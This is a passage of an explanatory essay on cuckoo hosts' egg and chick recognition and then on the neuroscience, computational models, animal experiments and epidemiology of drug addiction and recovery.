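The argument is easy to check for a pair that nests twice. Learning makes no difference if a cuckoo comes both times or neither time. If one comes only the first time, a pair that learns will throw out its own second brood and lose all of it. If one comes only the second time, the pair will throw out the cuckoo and gain whatever it can still raise that year. With a fixed chance p of a cuckoo at each nest, both of these histories have the same probability, p(1 − p). The advantage of learning is therefore

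p(1 − p) × (young raised after rejecting the cuckoo − young in a full brood)

This is negative unless a late replacement brood is worth more than a full one. Rejecting eggs benefits the host once cuckoos are common enough, but here the result is the same however common they are. This difference explains why the same bird can be good at recognising eggs and bad at recognising chicks, which the life-dinner principle could not explain.

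By the same argument, hosts can safely learn to recognise chicks when some of their own survive beside the parasite, so parasites raised in mixed broods should look like the hosts' young. The University of Cambridge's *Cheating birds mimic host nestlings to deceive foster parents* reports that parasitic finches in Zambia that grow up alongside host chicks imitate them very accurately.

Parents don't need to know what their chicks look like to detect a parasite that begs too hard. They could abandon any nest where the begging goes beyond a certain level. In game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others do, this possibility puts a ceiling on exaggeration. Suppose a full brood is worth four young and a pair that abandons its nest can still raise one. Abandoning a cuckoo gains one chick, and abandoning a brood of the pair's own loses three. If a fraction f of the host's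 own broods also beg beyond the chosen level, the rule pays when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × f × 3

Abandoning noisy nests helps warblers only if few of their own broods call as fast as a cuckoo. That share, f, must be below about 2% when cuckoos are in 6% of nests, but can be as high as 9% when they are in 22%. A cuckoo is therefore safe only if enough host broods beg at least as hard as it does, and the more common cuckoos become, the less hard it can safely beg. A cuckoo makes 5.6 calls a second and a warbler brood makes 3.6, but the cuckoo's safety depends on how often very hungry broods reach its rate.

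### Resistance within one life

Hosts can change their behaviour without any genetic change. Reed warblers rejected only 3% of model eggs that resembled their own, but 56% when researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos visited 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and only 2% to 6% a decade later. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected model eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this drop too fast for evolution, so individual birds were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around.

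Some hosts do abandon cuckoo chicks. Spinney reports that female superb fairy-wrens abandon 40% of the lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests, and never desert their own broods. Kilner attributes this to the long Australian breeding season. A fairy-wren can nest three or four times a year, so it can learn over many broods, whereas Lotem assumes that a host learns only from its first brood. Field workers reported in 2003 that even reed warblers desert about 15% of cuckoo chicks, perhaps without recognising them. A pair that gave up on any chick that needed food for too long would sometimes desert a cuckoo.

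### Resistance across generations

Birds seldom reject strange eggs if they nest in holes, which cuckoos can't enter, or feed their chicks on seeds, which young cuckoos can't live on. Egg rejection has therefore probably evolved in response to parasites, and this takes time. Brown-headed cowbirds have spread across North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests. According to Davies, the grassland and scrub birds that have long lived with cowbirds reject their eggs more strongly than forest birds that have only recently met them. Among the old hosts, the species that lose most to cowbirds also reject most. The new hosts don't show this pattern, which is what one would expect if selection has not yet had time to act.

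The large-billed gerygone, a small Australian songbird parasitised by the little bronze-cuckoo, has evolved a way around Lotem's problem. *Evicting cuckoo nestlings from the nest* describes gerygones pulling struggling cuckoo chicks out of their nests. Birds in Backyards' *Study reveals how a mother always knows her chicks* reports that they usually do this within a few hours of the chicks hatching. Noh, Gloag and Langmore (2018), in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, found that the parents judge chicks partly by how many down feathers they hatch with. The researchers conclude that gerygones must be born knowing most of what a chick should look like, because learning it from a first brood would be very risky. Experience still plays a part, since seeing an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying affects whether they reject a chick.

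One bad brood can't corrupt an inborn standard, but a bird can't acquire such a standard during its lifetime. It has to spread through the population, and parasitised pairs go on losing their young while it does. The parasite also evolves in response. Little bronze-cuckoo chicks now closely resemble gerygone chicks, because hosts were more likely to throw out those that didn't. In *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos* (2024), Langmore, Grealy and colleagues combined two decades of field observations with DNA from museum specimens. They found that where bronze-cuckoos use several hosts, the pressure to resemble each host's young has made the cuckoos diverge genetically, even when they live in the same area, and that this process can produce new species.

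Good mimicry doesn't necessarily defeat the hosts. In New Caledonia, the chicks of another gerygone species may be bright or dark, and the cuckoo's chicks closely match several features of both types. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* found that the parents threw out cuckoo chicks and never their own. Parents judging by appearance alone should make some mistakes, so these hosts may rely on something besides sight.

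## How do addictive drugs take over motivation?

Drugs and electric currents act directly on the brain. Dawkins compared a cuckoo chick's gape to a drug, but the chick can influence its hosts only through what they see and hear.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds, working with a student, Peter Milner, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and let the animal roam. Olds pressed a button to send quarter-second bursts of current through the electrode. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) reported that the current worked as a reward. Rats would press a lever to switch it on. Some of Olds's rats pressed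 for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

The effect depended on where the electrode was. In one early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, the animals repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 points, avoided stimulation at 11 and showed neither response at the other 29.

Hungry rats can choose brain stimulation over food, even to the point of starvation, when they have very little time for both. In an experiment that Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965, rats could eat only during one session of about an hour a day. During that session, they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation, and some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. People often retell this as rats ignoring food until they die, usually without mentioning the feeding conditions.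 The experiment doesn't show that a rat with food always available would starve.

Researchers have also let people stimulate their own brains electrically. Redish (2021) notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that the stimulation people were most eager to repeat was not always the most pleasant. The current could therefore make someone repeat an action without making them enjoy it more.

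### Dopamine as a prediction error

Researchers used to think that dopamine produced pleasure, because rewarding brain stimulation and many addictive drugs release it. In the early 1990s, recordings by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his team suggested another role. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when an animal received an unexpected reward. Once the animal had learned that a cue came before the reward, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the reward. If the reward then failed to arrive, the neurons paused their firing.

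Redish explains the pattern with a soda machine. If the machine gives you two sodas for the price of one, you will be more willing to use it again, and if it gives you nothing, you will be less willing. If it gives you the one soda you paid for, you enjoy the drink but have nothing to learn. The dopamine burst depends on how surprising the reward is, not on how much you enjoy it.

In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this signal as the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists had developed for machines. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation leads to, called its value, and corrects the estimate after each experience:

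error = γ × (reward + value of the next situation) − current value

new value = current value + learning rate × error

For example, a natural reward might be worth 1, arrive without delay and have nothing of value after it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction error on the first visit is 1, so the learned value rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second visit the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. The value levels off at 1, where the error is zero and learning stops. By then only the cue that announces the reward is still a surprise, so the dopamine burst moves to the cue.

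### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Drugs raise dopamine in several ways. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing it, amphetamine makes them release more, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to a temporal-difference learner. He added a drug-induced surge, D, to the error and assumed that no amount of expectation could bring the error below D:

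error = max[γ × (reward + value of the next situation) − current value + D, D]

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1, the same as the natural reward, plus a surge of 0.1. The learning rate is again 0.1, the reward comes without delay, and nothing of value follows it.

| Visits | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
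| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10.77 |

For about the first twenty visits, the drug's value is only slightly higher. Once it reaches 1, the error would normally shrink towards zero, but it can't fall below 0.1. Each further visit therefore adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the value passes 10 on visit 923.

The drug's value grows without limit only because of the second D in the formula. If expectation could cancel the surge, the value would level off at 1.1, and the drug would be no different from a natural reward that was 10% larger. So the model depends on the assumption that the brain can't learn to expect the surge.

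It also predicts that users still respond to prices and alternatives, but less and less as they keep using the drug. Once the natural reward's value has levelled off at 1, a cost of 0.5 always removes half of it. The same cost removes half the drug's value after 23 visits, but less than 5% after 1,000. Early use looks like ordinary enjoyment, and compulsion builds gradually without any change in how the brain responds to dopamine.

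Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated exposure. He ran the simulation again with dopamine losing 1% of its effect each time the learner received the drug. The behaviour was similar, but the values stayed finite. In the example above, the extra 0.01 per visit would shrink too, so the later additions would total less than 1 and the drug's value would never exceed about 2.

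### Where the tests went against the model

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone always comes before food, and a researcher then starts switching on a light along with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. If a drug replaces the food and always produces a prediction error of at least D, blocking shouldn't occur, and the light should become attractive too.

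In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine and found ordinary blocking. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine raises dopamine levels between neurons but makes dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases the bursts of firing thought to carry the prediction error.

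In the experiment, 134 rats received either food or nicotine. Some rats spent ten days learning that one cue, a tone or a light, came with the reward. A comparison group received the same cue and rewards, but at separate times. For four more days, both groups received the reward together with a new cue. The rats could then press a lever that switched on the new cue or a lever that did nothing.

Among the rats that received food, the comparison group made 69% of its presses on the lever for the new cue, while rats that had already learned another cue made 59%, which shows blocking. The figures for the nicotine rats were 55% and 57%, which show no sign of blocking. But this result can't rule blocking out, because the comparison group's 55% is too close to the 50% expected from random pressing to show that those rats had learned anything about the new cue.

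Jaffe and colleagues then separately analyzed the seven nicotine rats that had responded most strongly to the original cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the original cue and 74% for the new one, a drop that was not statistically significant. Eight comparable food rats showed a significant drop, from 92% to 66%. This is weaker support for the model than Redish's 2021 chapter suggests. The chapter treats the result as exactly what the model predicted, but a real drop can easily miss significance with only seven animals, and the analysis had no comparison group of strong responders that had never learned another cue.

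A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's formula, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose produces a positive error, but it didn't. Redish suggests that the model may describe only the minority of animals that lose control of their intake, in which case averaging across the whole group would hide them.

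The model did better in predicting that an experienced user's brain would show two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have found both in rats, but Aragona and colleagues reported in 2009 that the cue's surge occurs in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug's in the shell. The formula's single error signal doesn't explain why the surges occur in different places.

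### Wanting a drug without liking it more

In Redish's model, a drug becomes more attractive because the learner keeps raising the value it assigns to the drug. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, defend a different explanation, which they first published in 1993. They distinguish wanting, the pull that a reward and its cues exert, from liking, the pleasure of consuming it, and argue that dopamine drives wanting. In some people, drugs make the dopamine system lastingly more sensitive, so these people come to want drugs more without liking them more.

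Some of the evidence comes from the recognisable expressions of pleasure and disgust that rats make when they taste something. Redish describes experiments in which Berridge and Robinson found that changing dopamine signals altered how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but didn't change these expressions, while changing opioid signals did. This is consistent with the case of the people who were keenest to repeat brain stimulation that wasn't the most pleasant. The rat experiments are good evidence that wanting and liking can separate, but they don't by themselves show that sensitisation causes addiction in people.

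Redish regards the value in his model as closer to wanting than to liking, so the two accounts agree on this point, but they differ on how quickly wanting can change. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) recalculates wanting each time an animal meets a cue, using what the animal has learned and the state of its brain at that moment. For illustration, if the brain's state multiplies a learned value of 1, and sensitisation raises the multiplier from 1 to 3, the cue becomes three times as attractive at the next encounter, with no further experience of the drug. In the worked example of Redish's model, the drug's value takes 223 visits to reach 3.

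Sensitisation can therefore explain why a single cue can set off a strong craving after a long period without the drug, and why someone might crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Some people with Parkinson's disease develop addiction-like behaviour while taking medication that acts on dopamine, which also suggests that a change in brain chemistry can increase wanting. But Robinson and Berridge hold that only some individuals are vulnerable to sensitisation, so the theory needs a separate account of who they are.

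### Opponent processes and a shifted set point

Other researchers think people keep taking drugs mainly because they feel bad without them. In 1974 Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain responds to a strong pleasure with an opposing reaction, which brings mood back towards normal and outlasts the pleasure. The opposing reaction grows with repeated use.

Suppose a drug lifts mood by 10 points. In a new user, the opposing reaction subtracts 2, so the user feels 8 points better than normal on the drug and 2 points worse after it wears off. After months of use, the opposing reaction has grown to 9 points, so the user feels only 1 point better than normal on the drug and 9 points worse without it. The high has shrunk, but taking the drug now improves mood by 10 points (from 9 below normal to 1 above), compared with 8 at first (from normal to 8 above).

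George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended this idea by proposing, as Redish summarises it, that the system doesn't fully recover between doses and the level it treats as normal moves in the negative direction. The user then needs the drug to get back to where they started. In *Why our brains are wired for addiction* (Williams, 2025), the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke describes patients who use more "just to feel normal". Jodi Prochaska, also at Stanford, says smokers may take about 200 puffs a day to avoid withdrawal.

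Williams reports that withdrawal symptoms typically peak within three days and improve by the fourth week, whereas craving can last for months or years. Relief from withdrawal is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for craving. Incentive sensitisation and learned associations can more easily explain the later craving. Opponent processes better explain the daily pattern of heavy use, since a dependent smoker's next cigarette follows so soon after the last one.

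The two mechanisms can also work together. Boris Gutkin and colleagues proposed in 2006 that long exposure to nicotine lowers background dopamine. In their model, this weakens learning about everything else, so nicotine cues gain importance partly because other cues matter less.

### Cocaine as a growing need

The drive-reduction formula makes the idea of a shifting set point more precise. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, suppose that cocaine raises an internal variable, probably related to the background level of dopamine, that the brain regulates much as it regulates blood sugar. A dose is rewarding when it brings this variable closer to its set point. But each dose also raises the set point slightly, and the set point falls only slowly when the animal goes without the drug.

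The model is meant to explain a result in rats. Rats that can give themselves cocaine for one hour a day take a low and steady amount. With six hours a day, their intake climbs over the following days until it is three times as high. In simulations, the dividing line between steady and climbing intake was about three hours a day.

A simple calculation shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose each hour of access to cocaine raises the set point by 7 units, and each hour without it lowers the set point by 1, though never below its starting level. One hour of access adds 7 units, which the other 23 hours remove. Three hours add 21, which the remaining 21 hours cancel. Six hours add 42 but leave only 18 hours for recovery, so the set point ends each day 24 units higher, until it reaches its biological limit. A higher set point also takes more cocaine to maintain. If the body clears 10% of the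 drug every hour, maintaining a level of 10 takes 1 unit an hour, and a level of 20 takes 2.

The model can also explain behaviour that looks compulsive. When researchers paired each dose of cocaine with an electric shock, rats used to either one-hour or six-hour access soon cut down. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, but the one-hour rats were still taking less three sessions later. In the simulation, the six-hour animals need cocaine enough to risk an occasional press, so they discover that the shocks have stopped, while many of the one-hour animals never try. Keramati and colleagues conclude that apparently compulsive drug-seeking can be a deliberate attempt to meet a greatly increased need, whereas many other theorists treat it as a habit that no longer depends on its consequences.

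They also tested a prediction that sets their model apart from earlier ones. In the squared version of the formula, a dose is worth taking only when the level is more than half a dose below the set point. With a set point of 10 and a dose of 1, a rat waits until the level drops to 9.5, and the dose then takes it to 10.5. If the researcher secretly cuts the dose to 0.125, the rat's next injection takes the level only to 9.625, and it needs three more to reach 10, so the model predicts a short burst of injections right after the cut. In earlier models, rats press as soon as the level falls to the set point, so they would have no shortfall to make up with a burst.

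Keramati and colleagues cut the dose by this proportion for 21 rats halfway through a two-hour session. After the cut, the first two gaps between injections were significantly shorter than the gaps once the rats had settled down, as the model predicted. In earlier data from 17 rats, those that started taking cocaine at lower doses also reached higher maximum rates, as expected if rats differ in their set points.

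A raised set point alone can't explain relapse. After researchers disconnect the lever from the cocaine supply, rats gradually stop pressing it, but a single free injection starts them off again. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the rats have learned that pressing is useless when they have no cocaine in their bodies, but the injection puts them back in a state in which pressing used to work. Their model therefore depends on learning as well as the need for cocaine. It predicts that even after a rat has stopped pressing both with and without cocaine in its body, its intake will return to the escalated level within one session if the drug becomes available again. Keramati and colleagues did not test this prediction.

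The homeostatic account fits rats' cocaine intake better than Redish's 2004 model does. When researchers change the size of a dose, rats change how often they take it, and their total intake stays about the same. In Redish's model, the drug's value grows with every dose, so rats would have no reason to stop at any particular level. But Keramati and colleagues concentrated on cocaine because other drugs lacked comparable data, and studies of animals with a short history of controlled access may reveal little about people who have lost control. Redish came to think that homeostatic models may describe ordinary users, while models in which value keeps growing describe addicted ones. He now regards addiction as a symptom that can arise from several failures in how the brain makes decisions. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* criticizes models built on prediction errors on more basic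 grounds, arguing that treating addiction as a pathological compulsion may miss what addicted people experience.

### Are drugs really hijacking anything?

Nicotine, morphine and cocaine are poisons that plants evolved to deter herbivores. When researchers genetically reduced nicotine production in wild tobacco, the plants lost three times as much leaf area to herbivores. In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) ask why people find such chemicals rewarding. They argue that the human body shows signs of a very long history with plant poisons, which challenges the usual answer that human brains evolved in a world without drugs and so have no defence against them.

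Their main evidence is the cytochrome P450 family of liver enzymes, which break down toxins, including the active ingredients of many drugs. If people's ancestors had stopped encountering such toxins, mutations should gradually have ruined the genes for these enzymes, but in most people the enzymes still work. A study of 11 of the genes in 93 people found only about a quarter as much variation at sites where a mutation alters the enzyme as at sites where it does not, which suggests that selection has been removing harmful changes. Extra copies of one gene, whose enzyme breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds, are especially common in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, which contains an amphetamine-like stimulant.

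People also seem to recognise these substances as poisons when they first try them, as new smokers often feel sick. Intensely pleasurable drugs are much less popular than tobacco. In the year covered by a 2004 survey, 34% of Americans used tobacco and 0.2% used heroin. Sullivan and colleagues also criticise the theory's reliance on Olds and Milner's experiments, because nothing in a rat's natural life resembles an electric current in its brain.

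A later version of this argument holds that the brain evolved to regulate its intake of plant toxins. Children mostly avoid them, and so, to a lesser extent, do women of childbearing age, as expected if the toxins can harm a developing body. Adults may once have benefited from them. Nicotine kills parasitic worms in livestock, and Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people evolved a taste for such chemicals because they harmed parasites more than they harmed people. They propose tests, such as checking whether animals infected with worms take more of these substances, but they report no such experiment. If they are right, an infected ancestor who chewed tobacco benefited from it, so the drug was not hijacking a drive.

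One objection is that modern drugs are purer and reach the brain faster. In Williams's article, the addiction researcher Keith Humphreys says that the weakness hardly mattered until global trade and industrial chemistry made highly addictive substances easy to get. Sullivan and colleagues answer that wild tobacco generally contained more nicotine than the domesticated plants in commercial cigarettes, and that traditional users smoked drugs or chewed them with substances that helped the active chemical pass through the lining of the mouth and bypass the liver. These points are fairly convincing for tobacco and coca leaves but much less so for injected heroin.

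Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) note in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* that drugs can be more addictive the faster they reach the brain, though nobody knows why. To test whether fast delivery makes the accompanying cues more attractive, they gave rats cocaine injections lasting either 5 or 90 seconds, each paired with a light. After long training, both groups would press a lever just to see the light, which had become about equally rewarding for each. This rules out one simple explanation of why faster delivery is more addictive, but not the effect itself.

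Liver enzymes are also weak evidence about desire. They clear poisons already in the body, and they could have evolved mainly to deal with toxins in food, even if the brain's reward system remained easy to exploit. Long exposure doesn't guarantee resistance either, since reed warblers still feed cuckoo chicks. Sullivan and colleagues limit their argument to why people start taking drugs and accept that it need not conflict with theories of long-term addiction. Their evidence counts heavily against the idea that drugs simply feel good from the first dose, but much less against the models of Redish or Keramati, in which the problem develops with repeated use.

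A drug can also hijack an animal's motivation while the animal still regulates its intake. The rats with six hours of access carefully adjusted how often they took cocaine when the dose changed, but the drug had raised the level they were trying to maintain.

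## How many become addicted, and what pulls them back?

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it. In the early 1990s the National Comorbidity Survey interviewed Americans aged 15 to 54. According to *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use*, about 15% of those who had drunk alcohol had become dependent on it, and 32% of those who had used tobacco had become dependent on tobacco. James Anthony and colleagues published figures for other drugs from the same survey in 1994. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger American survey to estimate users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

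| Drug | Users who had become dependent (1990s survey) | Users expected to become dependent in a lifetime (2000s survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ so much partly because the later survey counted people as users only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes or used a similar amount of other tobacco, which excludes anyone who tried a few cigarettes and stopped. The later estimates also include dependence that had not yet developed at the time of the interviews.

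Other estimates for cannabis are higher. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use by Its Associations with Other* cites a figure of one in six or seven among people who have ever used it. A 2020 review by Janni Leung and colleagues found dependence in 13% of users and some kind of cannabis use disorder in 22%.

Worldwide figures cover current users. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, a 2026 review, estimates that 296 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021 and that 39.5 million of them, or 13%, had a drug use disorder. The United Nations' estimates for 2022 were 292 million users and 64 million people with a disorder, or 22%. An increase this large in one year probably comes from a change in method.

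These percentages depend partly on who tries each drug. People who try heroin differ from people who try beer, and would probably differ less if heroin were legal and cheap. Household surveys also miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead, so they probably understate the harm from heroin more than the harm from cannabis.

### Animals that carry on despite shocks

For *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats give themselves cocaine under the same laboratory conditions for about three months, much longer than in most studies. They tested whether each rat kept trying to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it kept taking the drug when a shock came with it. The Sun Journal reported that 17% of the rats met all three criteria.

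A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third of the group. If the three behaviours were unrelated, only about 4% of rats (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓) would have met all three, rather than 17%, so the behaviours tend to occur together. But the 17% doesn't measure how many rats were addicted, because every group has a top third, however mild its behaviour. The changes in the rats over time are better evidence. Oxford University Press' *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* reports that these behaviours grew only after many sessions, and only in the rats that later relapsed most strongly.

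In 2018 Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in Geneva studied addiction without a drug, using mice engineered so that laser light switched on their dopamine neurons. The mice could press a lever for the light for 40 minutes a day. After almost two weeks, the researchers added a shock to a third of the rewarded presses. About 40% of the mice soon cut down and 60% carried on, according to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). The mice that carried on had stronger connections between the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in decisions, and the dorsal striatum, which is involved in voluntary action. Weakening these connections made these mice give up, and strengthening them made the other mice persist. Both changes lasted six days.

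The team later repeated the test with cocaine in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum is associated with punishment-resistance compulsive-like* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022). Only 8 of 35 mice, or 23%, carried on despite the shocks. Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons therefore seems harder to give up than cocaine, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Before the shocks began, these eight mice had taken no more cocaine than the others and had worked no harder for it. Part of the difference in their brains appeared only during the days of punishment, so that part can't explain why they persisted at the start.

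### Saccharin or cocaine

In most of these experiments, the animals could only take the drug or do nothing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They were not short of food or water.

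The 43 rats in the main group preferred saccharin from the second day and ended up choosing cocaine only about 16% of the time. Across the experiments, 94% of rats preferred saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference. The preference for saccharin grew when both rewards required eight presses instead of two. It also held for 11 rats that had been given access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, during which their daily intake rose from 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days of choosing, none of them preferred cocaine.

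These results are a problem for Redish's 2004 model. If the drug's learned value kept growing, rats with weeks of heavy use should have lost interest in sweet water. Cocaine also raises dopamine much more than saccharin does, so the size of the dopamine surge doesn't predict what a rat will choose.

Saccharin also hijacked the rats' drive for food, since it tastes sweet but provides no energy. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is itself a supernormal stimulus, because mammals' taste receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. But the rats also preferred sugar water to cocaine, so their preference for sweetness over the drug doesn't depend on the sweetener lacking calories.

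Rats may choose saccharin over cocaine because cocaine's effect takes longer to arrive. Suppose a reward's value is its size divided by (1 + 0.1 × the delay in seconds). Saccharin has a size of 1 and arrives at once, so it is worth 1. Cocaine has a size of 2 but takes 60 seconds, so it is worth 2/7, or 0.29. If both rewards come two minutes later, saccharin is worth 1/13, or 0.08, and cocaine 2/19, or 0.11, so the rat should switch to cocaine. Rats do switch when researchers add a growing delay to both rewards.

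Lenoir and colleagues had delayed only the saccharin, by up to 18 seconds, and the rats still preferred it. In the example, saccharin would then be worth 0.36, still more than cocaine. But this explanation works only if cocaine's rewarding effect comes well after 18 seconds. The drug's effect on movement peaks about a minute after the injection, which fits, but its chemical effects in the brain peak within 20 seconds, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

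*A choice-based screening method for compulsive drug users in rats* reports that about 15% of rats keep choosing cocaine even when they are hungry and the alternative would relieve their hunger. Monkeys seem more vulnerable. In *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, rhesus monkeys that could get food only by choosing it over cocaine almost always chose cocaine for eight days, and they lost 6 to 10% of their body weight. However, the monkeys were offered plain food and the rats something intensely sweet, so species may not explain the difference.

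Heroin is harder for rats to give up than cocaine. In *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative*, Lenoir, Cantin and colleagues (2013) gave rats the same kind of choice, this time between heroin and saccharin. After long daily access to heroin, about half of the rats preferred it, and the preference outlasted withdrawal. So the finding that heavy use doesn't make rats more likely to choose the drug holds for cocaine but not for heroin.

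### A drug or a companion

Rats live in groups, but most drug experiments keep them alone. For *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door and spend a minute with a second rat. When the rats had to choose, up to 15 times a day, they almost always chose company. The result was the same for males and females, at different doses, and in rats that scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. The heroin-taking rats could therefore turn down a drug that rats often choose over saccharin, though the two experiments also differed in ways other than the alternative offered.

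Alcohol is an exception. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats almost always chose alcohol, even after long isolation, and whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger. A second laboratory found the same. These rats drank the alcohol, whereas the rats in the earlier studies received drugs by injection. Nobody knows whether that explains the difference.

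### How people stop

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop being dependent. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that half of those dependent on cocaine no longer met the criteria for dependence after about 5 years, compared with 6 years for cannabis, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. They expected 84% of people dependent on nicotine to stop meeting the criteria at some point in their lives, and more than 90% for each of the other drugs. Some of these people still used the drug, and the estimates rely on what survivors remembered.

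Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues followed 581 male offenders addicted to heroin whom California had placed in a compulsory treatment programme in the early 1960s. By 1997, 284 of them had died. Courts had selected these men, so their lives were probably harder than those of most heroin users. But household surveys interview only living people, so they would have missed these deaths.

The best-known evidence of recovery from heroin comes from US soldiers who served in Vietnam. In 1971 the Army began testing men's urine before they went home and kept those who failed until they were clean. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues then interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned that September. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had been addicted. About half of the addicted men used heroin at least once after coming home, but only 5% became addicted again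 within ten months and 12% within three years.

Most of the men would probably never have tried heroin if the Army had not sent them to Vietnam. When they came home, several things changed at once. Heroin had been cheap, and pure enough to smoke, in Vietnam, but at home it was expensive and weak. The men were also back among families and jobs, far from the places they associated with the drug. The study therefore can't show which change mattered most, but it is strong evidence that heroin addiction need not last once circumstances change.

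Contingency management changes one circumstance deliberately, by paying people to stay off a drug. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues published a trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine, all of whom received counselling. Half of them also earned vouchers for clean urine tests, three times a week for 12 weeks. The first clean test earned $2.50, each further one earned $1.25 more than the last, and every three in a row earned a $10 bonus. A failed or missed test sent the payment back to $2.50. Someone who passed all 36 tests earned

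36 × $2.50 + (1 + 2 + … + 35) × $1.25 + 12 × $10 = $997.50

The rising payments make a lapse more expensive the longer a person has been abstinent. In the voucher group, 75% stayed in treatment for the full 24 weeks, compared with 40% of the others. The longest run without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the other group. Ahmed (2010) connects such treatments with the rats that give up cocaine when they can choose something else.

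The benefit shrinks when the payments stop. In a 2021 analysis of 23 trials, Meredith Ginley and colleagues found that, up to a year later, people who had received incentives had 22% higher odds of abstinence than those who had received other treatments. This modest gain suggests that the payments can do more than postpone drug use.

### Disease or choice

The psychologist Gene Heyman treats such results as evidence that addiction is not a disease. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that behaviour is voluntary if its consequences can change it. By that test, taking cocaine is voluntary, but memory loss from Alzheimer's disease is not, because vouchers could not reverse it.

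Heyman also explains how ordinary choices can lead to addiction. Suppose f is the share of recent days on which someone used a drug, and each day of use makes every later day a little worse:

value of a day with the drug = 8 − 6f

value of a day without it = 5 − 6f

On any given day, using the drug is better than not using it by 3. But someone who uses it every day gets 2 a day, while someone who never uses it gets 5. A person who compares whole ways of life will stop. A person who considers one day at a time will keep using, and can become addicted even if no part of their brain malfunctions.

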